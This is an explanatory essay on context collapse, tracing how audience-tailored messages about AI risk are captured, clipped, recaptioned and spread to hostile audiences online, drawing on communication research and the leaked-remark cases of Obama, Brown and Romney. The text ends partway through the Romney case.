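# How AI risk messages made for one audience reach hostile ones online

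## What context collapse is, and how it differs from a leak

Context collapse is the merging of audiences that a speaker would normally address separately. People who warn about the risks of AI, and people who dispute those warnings, often choose arguments to suit their audience. Suppose an advocate tells a church group that AI threatens human dignity and tells a labour group that it threatens wages. Someone films both talks, and each group later sees the video of the other one. Some people in each group now wonder whether she made her argument to them only because it would appeal to them.

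She may sincerely believe both things. But each talk was an *audience-specific message*, with arguments, wording or emphasis chosen for one group, and she had counted on each group hearing only its own. A *hostile audience* (people already opposed to her or her cause, including those who watch for material they can use) can now play the two clips one after the other and invite viewers to conclude that she tells every audience what it wants to hear. A message's *exposure* is how likely it is to reach such people, and how many of them. The *damage* is what the speaker or the cause loses once it has reached them. A message can have high exposure and do little damage, or the reverse.

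### From separate halls to a single timeline

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of why people keep audiences apart in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which treats social life as a series of performances, some "frontstage" and some "backstage". The media researchers Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, illustrate the division with a workplace, where the office and meeting rooms are frontstage and people talk more frankly at happy hour. Goffman used the term "audience segregation" for a person's effort to ensure that those who see him in one role do not also see him in another. He thought this was necessary because a performer tends to let each audience suppose that this role is his most important one and that his dealings with them are special. The performer can create both impressions without saying anything false,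 but they are hard to keep up once the audience has watched him do the same for somebody else. The advocate with the two clips is in roughly this position.

Joshua Meyrowitz extended the argument to radio and television in *No Sense of Place* (1985). He argued that electronic media merged social situations that had been separate, and that this contributed to the rapid social change of the 1960s in the United States. His example is Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, who typically used one style with Black audiences and another with white ones, but faced both at once on broadcast television. As Marwick and boyd retell it, he could not seem authentic to both, so he chose the Black rhetorical style, which engaged his Black viewers and alienated the white ones.

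The story has become simpler with retelling. *Context Collapse*, a chapter outline for students from A First Look at Communication Theory, describes Carmichael switching between white and Black American language and mannerisms according to who was in the hall. But Frances Thornton, who wrote a thesis on his speaking in 1968, found that he used Black idiom with both kinds of audience, only more of it with Black listeners. She wrote that his manner changed too, with patience and love for Black audiences and arrogance for white ones. If Thornton was right, on television he gave up an adjustment of degree and tone, not a second public voice. Either way, Carmichael knew the cameras were there, and nobody leaked or cut his words.

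Some speakers deal with a mixed audience by coding the message so that only a particular group understands it. In an example that Marwick and boyd take from earlier research, George W. Bush included references in his speeches to hymns and Bible verses that evangelical listeners would recognise and others would miss. This works as long as nobody explains the code to the rest of the audience.

In a 2002 thesis at the MIT Media Lab, boyd drew on Goffman and Meyrowitz and wrote of "collapsed contexts". The anthropologist Michael Wesch used "context collapse" in a 2008 lecture on YouTube and again in a 2009 article about people recording themselves on webcams. Later critics usually argue with Marwick and boyd's paper, which appeared online in 2010 and in print in 2011.

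The paper's evidence is modest, as the two researchers acknowledge. They asked Twitter users questions on Twitter, such as "Who do you imagine reading your tweets?" and, later, which subjects they would not tweet about. They questioned their own followers, a sample of users from the public timeline, a set of users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers, and the holders of the most-followed accounts. They received 226 responses from 181 people. They did not seek a representative sample and do not say how common any answer was. Many of the replies were also public, so other users could see a respondent's claim never to think about an audience.

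The replies show that when people cannot see who is reading, they picture someone. This is the *imagined audience*, the people a speaker has in mind, who may not be the people who hear the message. Some respondents pictured friends, some fans, some only themselves, and several an ideal reader much like the writer ("a fellow nerd"). People with large followings could be more calculating. One conservative activist with 110,000 followers listed "political messaging" first among the things she had in mind. Many respondents also avoided certain subjects because of what Marwick and boyd call the "nightmare reader", the most sensitive person who might be looking, usually a parent, a partner or a boss. A political advocate's nightmare reader is a stranger looking for something to use against them. Ordinary users worried much less about strangers, so the study is a better guide to how speakers misjudge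 their audience than to what an opponent will do with the message.

Television already merged audiences. The internet added four properties, which The Society Pages' *context collapse a literature review* (2013) repeats from boyd: online content is persistent, replicable, scalable and searchable. Viewers who missed Carmichael's broadcast usually couldn't see it later, but an opponent can search for the church talk a year later, copy it and post it to far more people than heard it in church.

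In *Context collapse* (2014), the sociologists Jenny Davis and Nathan Jurgenson distinguish two kinds of collapse by intention. A *context collusion* is a merging of audiences that someone brings about on purpose, as when a couple invite family, friends and colleagues to their wedding. A *context collision* is a merging that the speaker did not intend, as when someone jokes about a colleague who turns out to be standing behind him. A hostile clip fits both definitions, because the opponent who posts it merges the audiences on purpose but the speaker never meant them to meet. Anyone using the terms for such a clip therefore has to say whose intention is at issue.

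### Leaks, recirculation and contextomy

The church talk could be leaked, resurfaced or taken out of context. Commentators tend to use these terms as if they meant much the same thing.

| Term | What happens | In the church example |
|---|---|---|
| Context collapse | Audiences merge that the speaker would normally address separately | Union members and churchgoers end up judging the same talk |
| Leak | Someone releases a message from a setting its speaker took to be closed | The pastor asked for no recording, and a guest recorded it anyway |
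| Recirculation | Someone passes on an already public message to people the speaker did not make it for | The church streamed the talk, and a critic reposted the stream |
| Contextomy | Someone quotes real words without the surrounding words, so that their meaning changes | She said "Some people call these machines our equals. They are wrong", and the clip stops after the first sentence |

Leaks and recirculation are ways a message reaches people outside its intended audience. Contextomy, which is quoting someone out of context in a way that distorts their meaning, can happen in either case. Context collapse is the merging of audiences that are usually separate, and it can happen without a leak, recirculation or contextomy, as it did to Carmichael. The best-remembered political cases, such as Mitt Romney's 2012 remarks to donors and Hillary Clinton's paid speeches, began as leaks.

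The labels matter because they affect how the speaker can reply. She can answer a leak by objecting that someone broke a confidence, and contextomy by publishing the whole recording. Neither reply helps much with context collapse on its own, because the full recording of the church talk will confirm that she spoke about dignity there and not about wages.

Recirculation is the kind of context collapse that people most often mistake for a leak, probably because it can feel like a breach even when no rule has been broken. In *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight*, the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom discusses journalists who build stories out of other people's tweets. She accepts that anyone posting from an unlocked account can expect readers beyond their followers, since the platform's design implies it, but she still calls the practice problematic. A good deal of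 political speech is technically public even though the speaker doesn't expect wide publicity.

Three borderline cases show how recirculation differs from a leak. In the first, an advocate gives a speech at an open event that only allies attend. She speaks as she would among friends, and a critic later posts the video. This is recirculation rather than a leak, because anyone could have attended and nobody had promised to keep the speech private. Her mistake was to assume that only allies would hear it.

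Another example is an advertisement that a campaign group shows only to one party's voters, on a platform that also keeps a public archive of political ads. Hardly anyone outside the target group has seen the ad, but it is public because anyone can find it in the archive. A reporter who finds it there and shows it to the other party's voters is recirculating it rather than leaking it.

The last example is a chief executive's memo to several thousand employees. If the executive believed the company's internal channels were closed, the memo's appearance in a newspaper is a leak, even if that belief was naive. But executives sometimes write "internal" memos expecting reporters to have them by evening. Publication is then a context collusion, and calling it a leak makes the memo seem more candid than it is. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of memo they are reading.

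### The objection that contexts do not collapse

Several researchers think the concept is overstated. *Does context really collapse in social media interaction?*, by the sociolinguists Szabla and Blommaert (2018), examines a Facebook forum for Polish migrants in the Netherlands, where collapse seemed sure to occur. In March 2016 a television journalist posted there asking greenhouse workers to talk about their conditions. Her Polish was poor, and a quarrel started over whether she could be a real journalist. Over five days 65 people took part and the post drew 192 responses, many of them abusive.

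The participants still coped well. They tagged the person they were answering, told latecomers that the journalist had since edited her post to explain her mistakes, and moved to private messages when necessary. At one point, four women kept four interlocking conversations going at once. Szabla and Blommaert conclude that contexts "multiplied and expanded into a mountain range". Users mostly address particular people online, and are not much disturbed when someone else joins in.

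This is good evidence that mixed audiences don't automatically produce confusion, but it is weaker evidence about hostile audiences. One exchange in the transcript suggests why. A woman rebuked another for attacking the journalist, the second woman explained that she had been defending the journalist, and the first apologised within seven minutes of the rebuke. They cleared up the misunderstanding because both were present in the same thread and willing to read a reply. When an opponent moves a clip to a different platform, the speaker usually isn't there, and people see the clip without her explanation.

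The anthropologist Elisabetta Costa concludes in *Social Media as Practices* that there is no context collapse on social media in Mardin, a town in southeast Turkey, and that scholars have mistaken English-speaking users' habits for properties of the technology. She spent 15 months among young people there in 2013 and 2014 and carried out more than 100 in-depth interviews. Most people in Mardin ran several Facebook accounts, commonly two to four. One shop owner had twelve, including separate ones for relatives, work friends, business and online gaming. On their public-facing pages, people behaved much as they would at a local wedding, formally dressed and aware of being on show. Pagh (2020) likewise argues that collapse is not built into the platforms. *People, posts, and platforms* (2022) holds instead that current technology does not let people separate their audiences effectively.

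Costa's own evidence narrows the disagreement. On Facebook, people in Mardin most feared that someone would steal their photographs and use them to dishonour the family. They had put up barriers between their audiences, but they worried constantly about those barriers. Some people elsewhere seem to have gone further. Sarmiento's (2024) ethnographic study found that a large proportion of participants no longer posted publicly or at all.

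So the strong version of the concept, that social media inherently merge everyone's audiences, looks wrong. Szabla and Blommaert call the uncertainty about who is listening "irrefutable", but would keep the term for cases where it causes real trouble. The concept still holds in a narrower form, because keeping audiences apart takes work and somebody else can undo it, even though people can sometimes do it very well. Public advocates and companies are less able to do this than the shop owner with twelve accounts. They can't speak under false names, because much of the force of what they say comes from who is saying it, so they use closed meetings and targeted advertisements instead.

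### Changing the emphasis and changing the claim

Anyone who needs the support of more than one group has a reason to tailor their message to each. Advocates of AI regulation want votes from legislators who share few values. AI companies talk to investors, customers, regulators and their own staff, who want to hear about different things. Industry groups that oppose a bill look for the objection most likely to persuade the person they are talking to. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. They can run a different advertisement for each party's voters. Tailoring need not be cynical. A union member has good reason to ask what AI will do to wages, and an answer about theology would not help them.

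A speaker can tailor a message by changing either its *emphasis* or its *claim*. She changes the emphasis when she picks different reasons, examples or words for different groups but would stand by all of them in front of everyone. She changes the claim when she tells one group something incompatible with what she tells another. One way to check is to ask whether someone who heard both talks would have to conclude that one of the two statements was not her real view.

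The advocate's messages to the church and the union are consistent, since AI could threaten both dignity and wages. They would contradict each other if she had told the church that dignity was her greatest worry and the union that wages were. When tailoring messages, using superlatives is probably the easiest way to contradict oneself without noticing.

The same check applies to her opponents. A company that talks to investors about revenue and to regulators about safety tests is changing its emphasis. If it tells investors that its software will replace most of a customer's clerical staff, but tells the clerks' union that it will replace nobody, it is making contradictory claims. An industry group may tell small businesses that it opposes a bill because of cost, and tell defence officials that it opposes the bill because of competition with China, as long as it believes both objections.

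Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose the advocate tells the church that she wants a ban on building superintelligent systems, but asks the union only for a retraining fund. The two talks don't contradict each other. But if the union endorses her believing that she wants only the fund, she has let its members form a false belief about her position. It seems fairer to count this as a change of claim, because the members would have wanted to know about the ban before endorsing her.

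Changing only the emphasis can still hurt a speaker. By Goffman's reasoning, a group will feel let down when it learns that its special concern was one of several, and some of Marwick and boyd's respondents thought it inauthentic to write for an audience at all. But the speaker can honestly reply that she believes both things and will say so to anyone, whereas a speaker who changed the claim itself cannot.

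Contextomy makes the two hard for an outsider to tell apart. If the advocate told the union that wages were her biggest worry for the next two years, and the clip ends at "worry", she appears to have contradicted what she told the church. A viewer would need the rest of the sentence to know that she had not.

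## How a message is captured, cut and passed to a hostile audience

A clip that ends at "worry" has usually passed through several people before a viewer sees it, and some of them may have had nothing against the advocate. For example, the church streams her fifty-minute talk, and about halfway through she says, "Some people call these machines our equals. They are wrong." Two days later, accounts that mock AI safety campaigners are sharing four seconds of the video with the caption "AI doomer tells church that machines are our equals".

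Before the message reached a hostile audience, somebody had to record the stream, cut it down and upload the clip to another platform. An opponent then had to write the caption, and other users and the platform's ranking system had to spread the post.

| Step | Who acts | What new viewers lose | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Someone watching the stream records the screen | The occasion, and how the congregation took it | Not streaming the talk, though a guest with a phone can still record it |
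| Cutting | An editor, perhaps a paid one, keeps four seconds | "They are wrong", and the other 49 minutes | Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim |
| Transfer | Someone uploads the clip to a different platform | The link to the full talk, its date and the comments under it | Software that detects copies, if the church has access to it |
| New caption | An opponent | The church's own title for the talk | A quick reply with the full passage, if she finds the post in time |
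| Amplification | Users who agree with the caption, then the ranking system | Any remaining sign of where the clip came from | Users who don't share it, or a feed that keeps it within one circle |

One person can do the first four steps in a few minutes. But often different people do them, with different motives, so whoever cut the clip may not have meant to hurt her.

### Screenshots

The process is quicker with written posts, because a screenshot captures and cuts in one action. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, sort examples from X, Facebook and Instagram into six motives. People share screenshots to move a post to another platform, to keep evidence in case the author deletes it, to put several posts side by side, to joke (often with a fabricated post), to add comments or markings, and to discuss a post without giving its author any engagement.

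The paper presents a set of categories with illustrations. Zaki and colleagues inferred the motives from the posts, and did not survey anyone or count how often each motive occurs. They also chose mostly harmless subjects, such as Taylor Swift, the chef Gordon Ramsay and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The list is a good guide to what screenshots can be used for, but it can't show how many are hostile.

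Most of the six would suit an opponent. An opponent could, for example, compare posts in a single image, with what the advocate wrote for churchgoers above what she wrote for union members. X lets a user quote only one post at a time, so the comparison needs a picture. Pictures also cross between platforms more easily than links. Facebook shows only a bare preview of a link to a tweet, and Zaki and colleagues think it does so to discourage people from sharing other platforms' material.

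Deleting a post doesn't remove the screenshots other people have saved. The British royal family's account once got the name of Princess Eugenie's fiancé wrong, deleted the tweet and posted a corrected version, but users had already shared a screenshot of the mistake. Readers who expect a deletion can save a copy first, and the author then no longer controls whether the post stays available. An opponent can also present the deletion as an admission of guilt.

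Screenshots deny the author engagement because they bypass the platform's own sharing tools. Quoting the advocate's post on X notifies her and may help the post spread, while sharing a screenshot of it does neither. A critic may have decent reasons for using a screenshot, such as not wanting to reward a post they think harmful or to attract abuse from its author's followers. But the advocate may not learn for days that a hostile audience is discussing her, and the figures on her own post won't show it.

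The image also leaves out replies and later corrections, and readers cannot click through to the rest of a thread. The person sharing it can crop it further or mark it up. In one of the paper's examples, someone has circled the word "poverty" in a tweet and pointed a red arrow at it.

A screenshot can also show a fake post. Zaki and colleagues describe a fabricated image of a tweet in which Natalia Solenkova, a Florida doctor, appeared to say that she would not regret taking a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. She suffered serious online harassment as a result. Other fakes begin as jokes. During Microsoft's global outage in July 2024, a satirical tweet in the name of Southwest Airlines went viral. People who knew of the airline's reputation for outdated computers could see the joke, but others could easily take the tweet as genuine. Once a fake like this spreads beyond the people who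 understand it, it can deceive others even though its author never meant it to.

Forged posts are hard to tell from deleted ones, because neither appears on the supposed author's page. Zaki and colleagues searched the live web and web archives for a tweet attributed to Elon Musk, found no trace of it, and classed it as satire. That check is reasonable for someone as closely watched as Musk. Finding no trace would be much weaker evidence that a post was fabricated if it were attributed to a little-known campaigner whose posts nobody archives, especially if she often deletes them.

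### Cutting clips from long recordings

Video takes more work because somebody has to find the right few seconds. *Lotus* (2025), a paper about software that makes short videos out of long ones, includes a study of how five professional editors do this by hand. The editors first chose a goal for the short video, then watched the long one and picked out passages that served that goal. They also considered whether each clip fitted the story they were building. One editor said that a good short video needs a compelling hook within the first three seconds.

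These editors made explainers, animations, commercials and documentaries, not political attacks, but a competent editor using their method could distort a talk without meaning to. The editor could keep "Some people call these machines our equals" because it is a good hook, and drop "They are wrong." An editor who has settled on a story will also tend to leave out whatever complicates it.

Political opponents have always been able to do this deliberately. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a super PAC supporting Donald Trump ran a television advertisement in which Joe Biden said only "nobody is going to be deported". The advertisement gave the false impression that his administration would never deport anyone who had entered the country illegally. The super PAC had to pay for airtime, but a clip can spread on social media for free.

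Some people now cut clips for a living. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) describes online marketplaces where agencies and companies advertise campaigns and freelance "clippers" compete to be paid per view. Clippers often upload dozens of copies of the same clips to several platforms and hope that one spreads. One agency offered $1 per 1,000 views for clips of baseball games, and an AI startup offered $25 per 1,000 for clips about its product. TheWrap's *Clipping Viral Social Videos Has Become Big Business* reports that the Los Angeles company Clipping pays its editors $300 to $1,500 per million views, and that many clips are designed to look like the work of fans.

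A clip can reach a far larger audience than the original recording. Michigan Public reports that the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker gets about 33,000 views for an average livestream and more than 700,000 for an average clip. In a press release published by Business News This Week, the firm Clipping Culture says it turned one 76-minute podcast interview into 1,640 short videos, which drew over 7 million views in a week. The full episode had 377,000 views on YouTube in its first six days. A firm that sells clips has an incentive to choose a flattering example, and one person can account for many views. Still, the gap is large enough that most people who saw any of the interview probably saw only pieces of it.

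AI companies and politicians already buy clips. Longreads (2026) quotes a Verge feature by Mia Sato, which reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a clipping campaign around the podcaster Joe Rogan's use of AI. Clippers were to use footage of him discussing AI with his guests. The Verge also found a campaign for Michael Carbonara, a congressional candidate in Florida, whose instructions barred clips of him saying anything "Anti-Trump", evidently because such clips could hurt him with the wrong audience.

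These clients were paying for promotional clips, so the examples are not evidence that anyone pays for hostile ones. But a clipper paid per view has an incentive to pick the most provocative passage and no reason to keep the qualification that follows it. Critics quoted in Digiday's *The case for and against clipping* say that the practice rewards extreme behaviour. The same article describes one recording session being turned into dozens of pieces, each reaching a different audience. A speaker's own staff can therefore produce different messages from one speech by cutting it differently for each group, and an opponent can collect the clips and compare them.

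The best data on political clips come from Japan. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (Miwa and Sasahara, 2026) covers 44,331 YouTube videos about the nine leading candidates in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Third parties made 6,358 of these by clipping existing footage, nearly three times as many as came from the candidates' own channels. Press reports suggest that people who ran clip channels devoted to one candidate wanted advertising revenue, and that some earned several million yen a month.

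Miwa and Sasahara found that clips had about 1.8 times as many views as ordinary videos, after allowing for length, date and the candidates mentioned. Clips also had 26% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views. The researchers call this attention "broad but shallow" and suggest that it spreads recognition of a candidate more than it creates committed supporters.

The study is a limited guide to hostile clips because it doesn't separate flattering clips from damaging ones. It also identifies clips mainly by the labels their makers gave them, so it would count an unlabelled clip as an ordinary video. And it can't show that cutting the footage caused the extra views, since clippers presumably choose popular material. If the pattern does hold for damaging clips, a very large number of people could watch a clip of a speaker and barely react, so a low comment count would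 be poor evidence that few people had watched.

### Uploading the clip and changing the caption

Platforms have recently made it harder to re-upload other people's videos. Digiday's *The clipping economy is changing as platforms crack down* reports that TikTok and YouTube have been acting against mass reposting. Instagram now lets eligible creators find videos that match their own and hide them, add a link crediting the original, or leave them up. In April 2026, Tubefilter's *YouTube reshuffles clipping by removing viewer options while bringing Clips to Shorts* reported that YouTube was removing viewers' tool for cutting segments from videos and giving creators a clipping tool instead.

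These measures protect creators' income and credit, but they'll do less for someone whose meaning has been changed by editing. A Meta spokesperson told Digiday that the company wants to favour original work over re-uploads that don't add "a unique perspective or meaningful edits". An opponent who adds commentary to the clip could argue that the commentary provides both. The tool also serves whoever published the footage, which here is the church, not the advocate. If the church hid the clip, critics would ask what it was trying to conceal. Adding a link is probably better, since it leads viewers to the full talk.

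YouTube's change may even leave speakers slightly worse off. Clips made with the old tool played from the original video, so a viewer could keep watching the original. Anyone can still record a screen, and a screen recording doesn't link back to its source.

A new caption is easy to write, and it sets viewers' expectations before they hear the message, even when the footage itself isn't misleading. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech about his fears in October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks responded by accusing the company of fear-mongering, so readers who found the speech through Sacks saw the accusation first. A caption can also misdescribe the setting, for example by calling a public stream a leaked recording.

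The advocate can't answer a caption until she has found the post. By the time she replies, other accounts may have copied the clip with their own captions, and few of their followers will see her reply to the original post.

### Why opponents share it

The best-known evidence is from an earlier period of social media. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that referred to the opposing political side, such as the names of its politicians. Each of these words was associated with about 67% more shares. (They describe this as an increase in the odds of a share, but their models predict the number of shares.) Each negative emotion word was associated with only 14% more shares, and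 words about the account's own side had no significant association with sharing.

This is a correlation, and counting names does not measure hostility. A liberal outlet's report that the House had impeached President Trump would count as a post about the out-group. But words about the other side strongly predicted "angry" and "haha" reactions on Facebook, which supports the hostile reading. Rathje and colleagues could not see who shared the posts or how the platforms' algorithms affected sharing.

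Rathje and colleagues also compared general political labels with politicians' names. Each use of a label such as "leftist" or "right-wing" was associated with 91% more shares, compared with 82% for the name of a famous politician and 43% for that of a member of Congress. Few people have heard of the advocate, so her name alone would probably add few shares to a clip. A caption that identifies her with a group the audience already dislikes might add many more. However, the only group labels in the study were party labels, and "AI doomer" may not provoke people in the same way, particularly because the argument about AI does not divide neatly by party.

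People are much less willing to share their opponents' posts. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) tracked a random sample of 1,437,774 Twitter users from 2016 to 2019, along with 2,624 accounts belonging to national politicians, pundits and news organisations. Users whom the researchers could classify as liberal or conservative shared about 13 posts from their own side for every one from the other side. The ratio was about 10 to 1 for liberals and 20 to 1 for conservatives.

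When these users did share an opponent's post, they were much more likely to add a comment. Liberals did so 37% of the time and conservatives 33%, compared with 8% and 6% for posts from their own side. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments rated 63% of the comments on opponents' posts as negative. Most shares of an opponent's post had no comment, so they can't all be counted as attacks.

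A hostile clip avoids this reluctance to share what opponents write, because the advocate's words appear in a post by someone on the viewer's own side. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that such posts about opponents spread well. Wojcieszak and colleagues counted only retweets and quote tweets, so their figures would miss anyone who shared an opponent's words as a screenshot.

A small number of people can spread a clip. *Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (Berriche, 2024), a doctoral thesis on French users of Twitter and Facebook, found that only a small group shared false news. Nearly 60% of the users in its Twitter sample followed none of the political accounts on its list. Those who shared false news were no less educated than other users, but they were more political and more critical of institutions. They also posted so much that they could help put their camp's opinions on the public agenda.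 A real clip with a slanted caption is not quite false news, but it may well depend on similar people to spread it.

More recent studies mostly agree that hostility attracts attention, though they find smaller effects or more exceptions. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that negative videos got about 12% more shares and 8% more views than neutral ones. Videos that appealed to a shared group identity got about 5% fewer views. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan US accounts around the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and Biden's withdrawal from the race eight days later. Hostility towards the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity became more important right after each side's leader was under threat. A hostile clip might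 therefore do better in an ordinary week than during a crisis.

"F*** You Biden" (2026), a study of political posts and replies on X during the 2024 presidential election, provides newer evidence of how the other side receives a post.

Republicans' posts used more toxic language, but Democrats' posts attracted more toxic replies. "F*** You Biden" attributes this difference to people replying across party lines.

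### Feeds that spread a clip and feeds that contain it

Amplification depends on the platform as well as on users, because the platform decides who sees a post next. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithmic For You feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content than its chronological Following feed. The increase in toxic content was 80% for left-leaning users, with no significant change for right-leaning users.

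Compared with users' Following feeds, the feed also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. So if a conservative account posts the clip of the advocate, X may well show it to her own left-leaning supporters. If a left-leaning account posts a clip of an industry lobbyist talking to conservatives, the feed would be less likely to show it to other conservatives. The audit covered one platform at one time, and it measured broad types of content, not the paths of individual clips.

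An audit cannot easily show how this affects people over time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies this with controlled experiments. It reports that audiences become more polarised and consume more ideologically extreme material when a ranking system both personalises results and rewards engagement.

Personalised feeds can also keep audiences apart. In June 2026 Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform whose users are widely thought to be mostly women, launched a World Cup channel, and many users believed it wanted to attract men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 comments from eight busy threads about the change. Several users said it hardly affected them because their feeds showed them only what they liked. One said her friend's homepage was full of makeup and travel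 while her own was cats, dogs and anime. Another said men and women on the platform often didn't even see each other.

Other users found that the separation failed. One had clicked "not interested" at least fifty times and still got World Cup posts. Another thought the platform took several visits to register her interest in anime but registered a single search about conflict between men and women immediately. If she was right, the separation is weakest for the contentious material that opponents are most likely to share, but one user's impression can't show how the system works.

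The study is small, and Zhou and Zhou do not claim that the threads represent the platform. It also relies on what people noticed, and people can't report posts their feeds never showed them. Even so, it is useful evidence against the idea that anything posted online will eventually reach everyone, and the church talk may only ever reach people who enjoy church talks.

This separation can both help and harm the advocate, though. Once a clip has entered a hostile circle, a personalised feed may keep it there, so fewer hostile people would see it than on an open feed. But she would also be less likely to find out about them, and the clip would be less likely to reach people who heard the whole talk and could say what was missing.

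### How the new audience reads the clip

Three older lines of experiments help show what people conclude about a speaker after seeing a clip, which feed studies cannot measure. None of these experiments tested a leaked clip about AI.

In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), the communication researcher Matthew McGlone found that a misleadingly shortened quotation, or contextomy, could still affect readers' impressions of the person quoted after they had seen the original context. This is discouraging for the advocate, who would naturally respond by publishing the full recording. Her situation may be worse than in McGlone's study, since most people who see the clip will never look at the recording. However, he tested written quotations, and people who watch a video that ends abruptly might suspect it was cut.

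People may trust a message more when they think the speaker doesn't know they are listening. In *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications* (1962), Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger had students listen to a conversation. Some believed the speakers knew they were listening, and others believed they were overhearing it. The overheard conversation changed opinions more, but mainly among listeners with a personal stake in the subject, such as smokers who heard a discussion of smoking and lung cancer. The usual explanation is that people who think they are overhearing something don't suspect the speaker of trying to persuade them.

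A hostile clip often gives viewers this sense of listening in, especially with a caption like "what she tells churches when she thinks nobody else is listening". They may then take the clip as her real opinion and her public statements as a performance. But Walster and Festinger measured whether listeners moved towards the speakers' view, and an opponent who believes the advocate is sincere may just dislike her more. The students in their study thought they had overheard the conversation by chance, whereas a clip comes from someone who plainly wants to make a point. The result applies more directly to neutral viewers, who might occasionally find a speaker's argument more convincing if they hear her make it in private as well as in public.

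People seem to give information more weight when they believe it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported three experiments on US foreign policy. Participants judged secret information to be of higher quality than public information, and thought decisions wiser when they were based on secret information. They also rated the same content more highly when the researchers described the documents containing it as secret. This last result is the most useful here because only the label differed.

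The experiments concerned government documents, where there is some reason to expect officials to classify the more valuable material. They measured the perceived quality of information, not the sincerity of a speaker, so applying the results to a clip requires a further assumption. If the effect also applies to clips, an opponent benefits from labelling public footage "leaked". The church put its stream on its own website, but a viewer who sees four seconds of it on another platform can't easily tell.

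## What leaked remarks did to political campaigns

A clip can change what viewers think of a speaker without changing what they do. Election campaigns are the best place to look for effects on behaviour, because pollsters asked the same questions before and after a remark got out.

Commentators on these episodes often fail to distinguish between news coverage, the speaker's favourability and vote share. A remark can dominate the news for a week and barely affect favourability or votes. Pollsters usually report favourability as a net figure, the share of people with a favourable view of the speaker minus the share with an unfavourable one.

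### Obama's "bitter" voters (2008)

On 6 April 2008, two weeks before the Pennsylvania primary, Barack Obama spoke to donors at a San Francisco fundraiser. By his own account, included in a Clinton campaign release archived by The American Presidency Project, someone had asked why working-class Pennsylvanians were slow to support him. He said jobs had been leaving their towns for 25 years, so it was not surprising that "they get bitter, they cling to guns or religion".

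The event was closed to the press, but Mayhill Fowler, a Huffington Post blogger who supported Obama, attended and recorded it, according to Time. Her report appeared on 11 April, five days after he spoke.

Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama's rival for the Democratic nomination, told factory workers in Indianapolis that his comments were "elitist and out of touch". The Vindicator's *Obama's 'bitter' remarks gives Clinton new shot* reports that her supporters also handed out "I'm not bitter" stickers in North Carolina and organised a conference call of Pennsylvania mayors to denounce him. Within days she had a commercial about the comments.

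National polls hardly moved. Gallup (2008) had Obama ahead among Democrats by 50% to 41% in interviews on 10–12 April, and Roll Call's *Obama Maintains Strong Lead in Gallup Daily Poll* (2008) gives 50% to 40% for 11–13 April. Because those samples overlap, they would be slow to show a change, but Gallup found little sign of one after Monday night's interviews.

Pollsters disagreed about how much Clinton had gained in Pennsylvania. American Research Group, which had shown a tie at 45%, now put her ahead by 57% to 37%, according to PinkNews' *Obama lags behind Clinton in Pennsylvania poll* (2008). CNN's average of polls in the state moved much less, from a Clinton lead of four points to one of six, according to News 9 (2008). HuffPost plotted each pollster separately so that differences in method would not look like changes in support. This was sensible, but it can't correct for one firm drawing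 an odd sample.

Clinton won the primary by about nine points, so the remark may have cost Obama a few points in the state, although the candidates also held a televised debate on 16 April. The political scientist John Sides later found no discernible effect on voters' preferences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mitt Romney 'victim' remarks*.

### Gordon Brown's open microphone (2010)

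On 28 April 2010, eight days before a general election, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, talked in Rochdale with Gillian Duffy, a Labour supporter who challenged him about immigration. He got back into his car with his microphone still on and, thinking that only his aides could hear him, said the meeting had been a disaster and called her "just a sort of bigoted woman". Within hours, journalists were playing the words back to him, and Time describes a popular clip of him listening.

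Macintyre (2010), in *Yet there may be a backlash*, said the Conservatives and Rupert Murdoch's newspapers were gleeful. He expected the exchange to be the biggest media story of the campaign but doubted that it would "cut through" to voters. O'Neill (2010) treated it as proof of the political class's disdain for the white working class, turning an insult to one woman into an insult to millions.

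The first poll taken after the remark had Labour on 27%. This was unchanged from the previous YouGov poll, mostly conducted before it, and two points lower than the one before that (ForexLive, 2010). Labour won 29% of the national vote on 6 May and took the Rochdale seat from the Liberal Democrats.

Bourmeche uses 100 *Guardian* articles and 30 Ipsos MORI polls to argue that the remark had a major impact on Brown's career and Labour's image. The articles are good evidence of the coverage, but they don't reliably show how the remark affected votes, because Labour was already in trouble and the party leaders held their final televised debate the next day.

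### Romney's "47 percent" (2012)

In May 2012, Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, told wealthy donors at a private dinner in Florida that 47 percent of Americans would vote for Obama no matter what, because they were "dependent upon government" and believed they were victims. Scott Prouty, who was tending bar, filmed him. *Mother Jones* published the video on 17 September, seven weeks before the election.

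Obama's campaign used the video of Romney's 47% comment in television advertisements. HuffPost (2012) quotes a commentator who said the video had "killed Mitt Romney's campaign for president". Sides wrote *The myth of Mitt Romney's 47% comment won't die* (Good Authority, 2023) after a reviewer of a new Romney biography repeated that claim.

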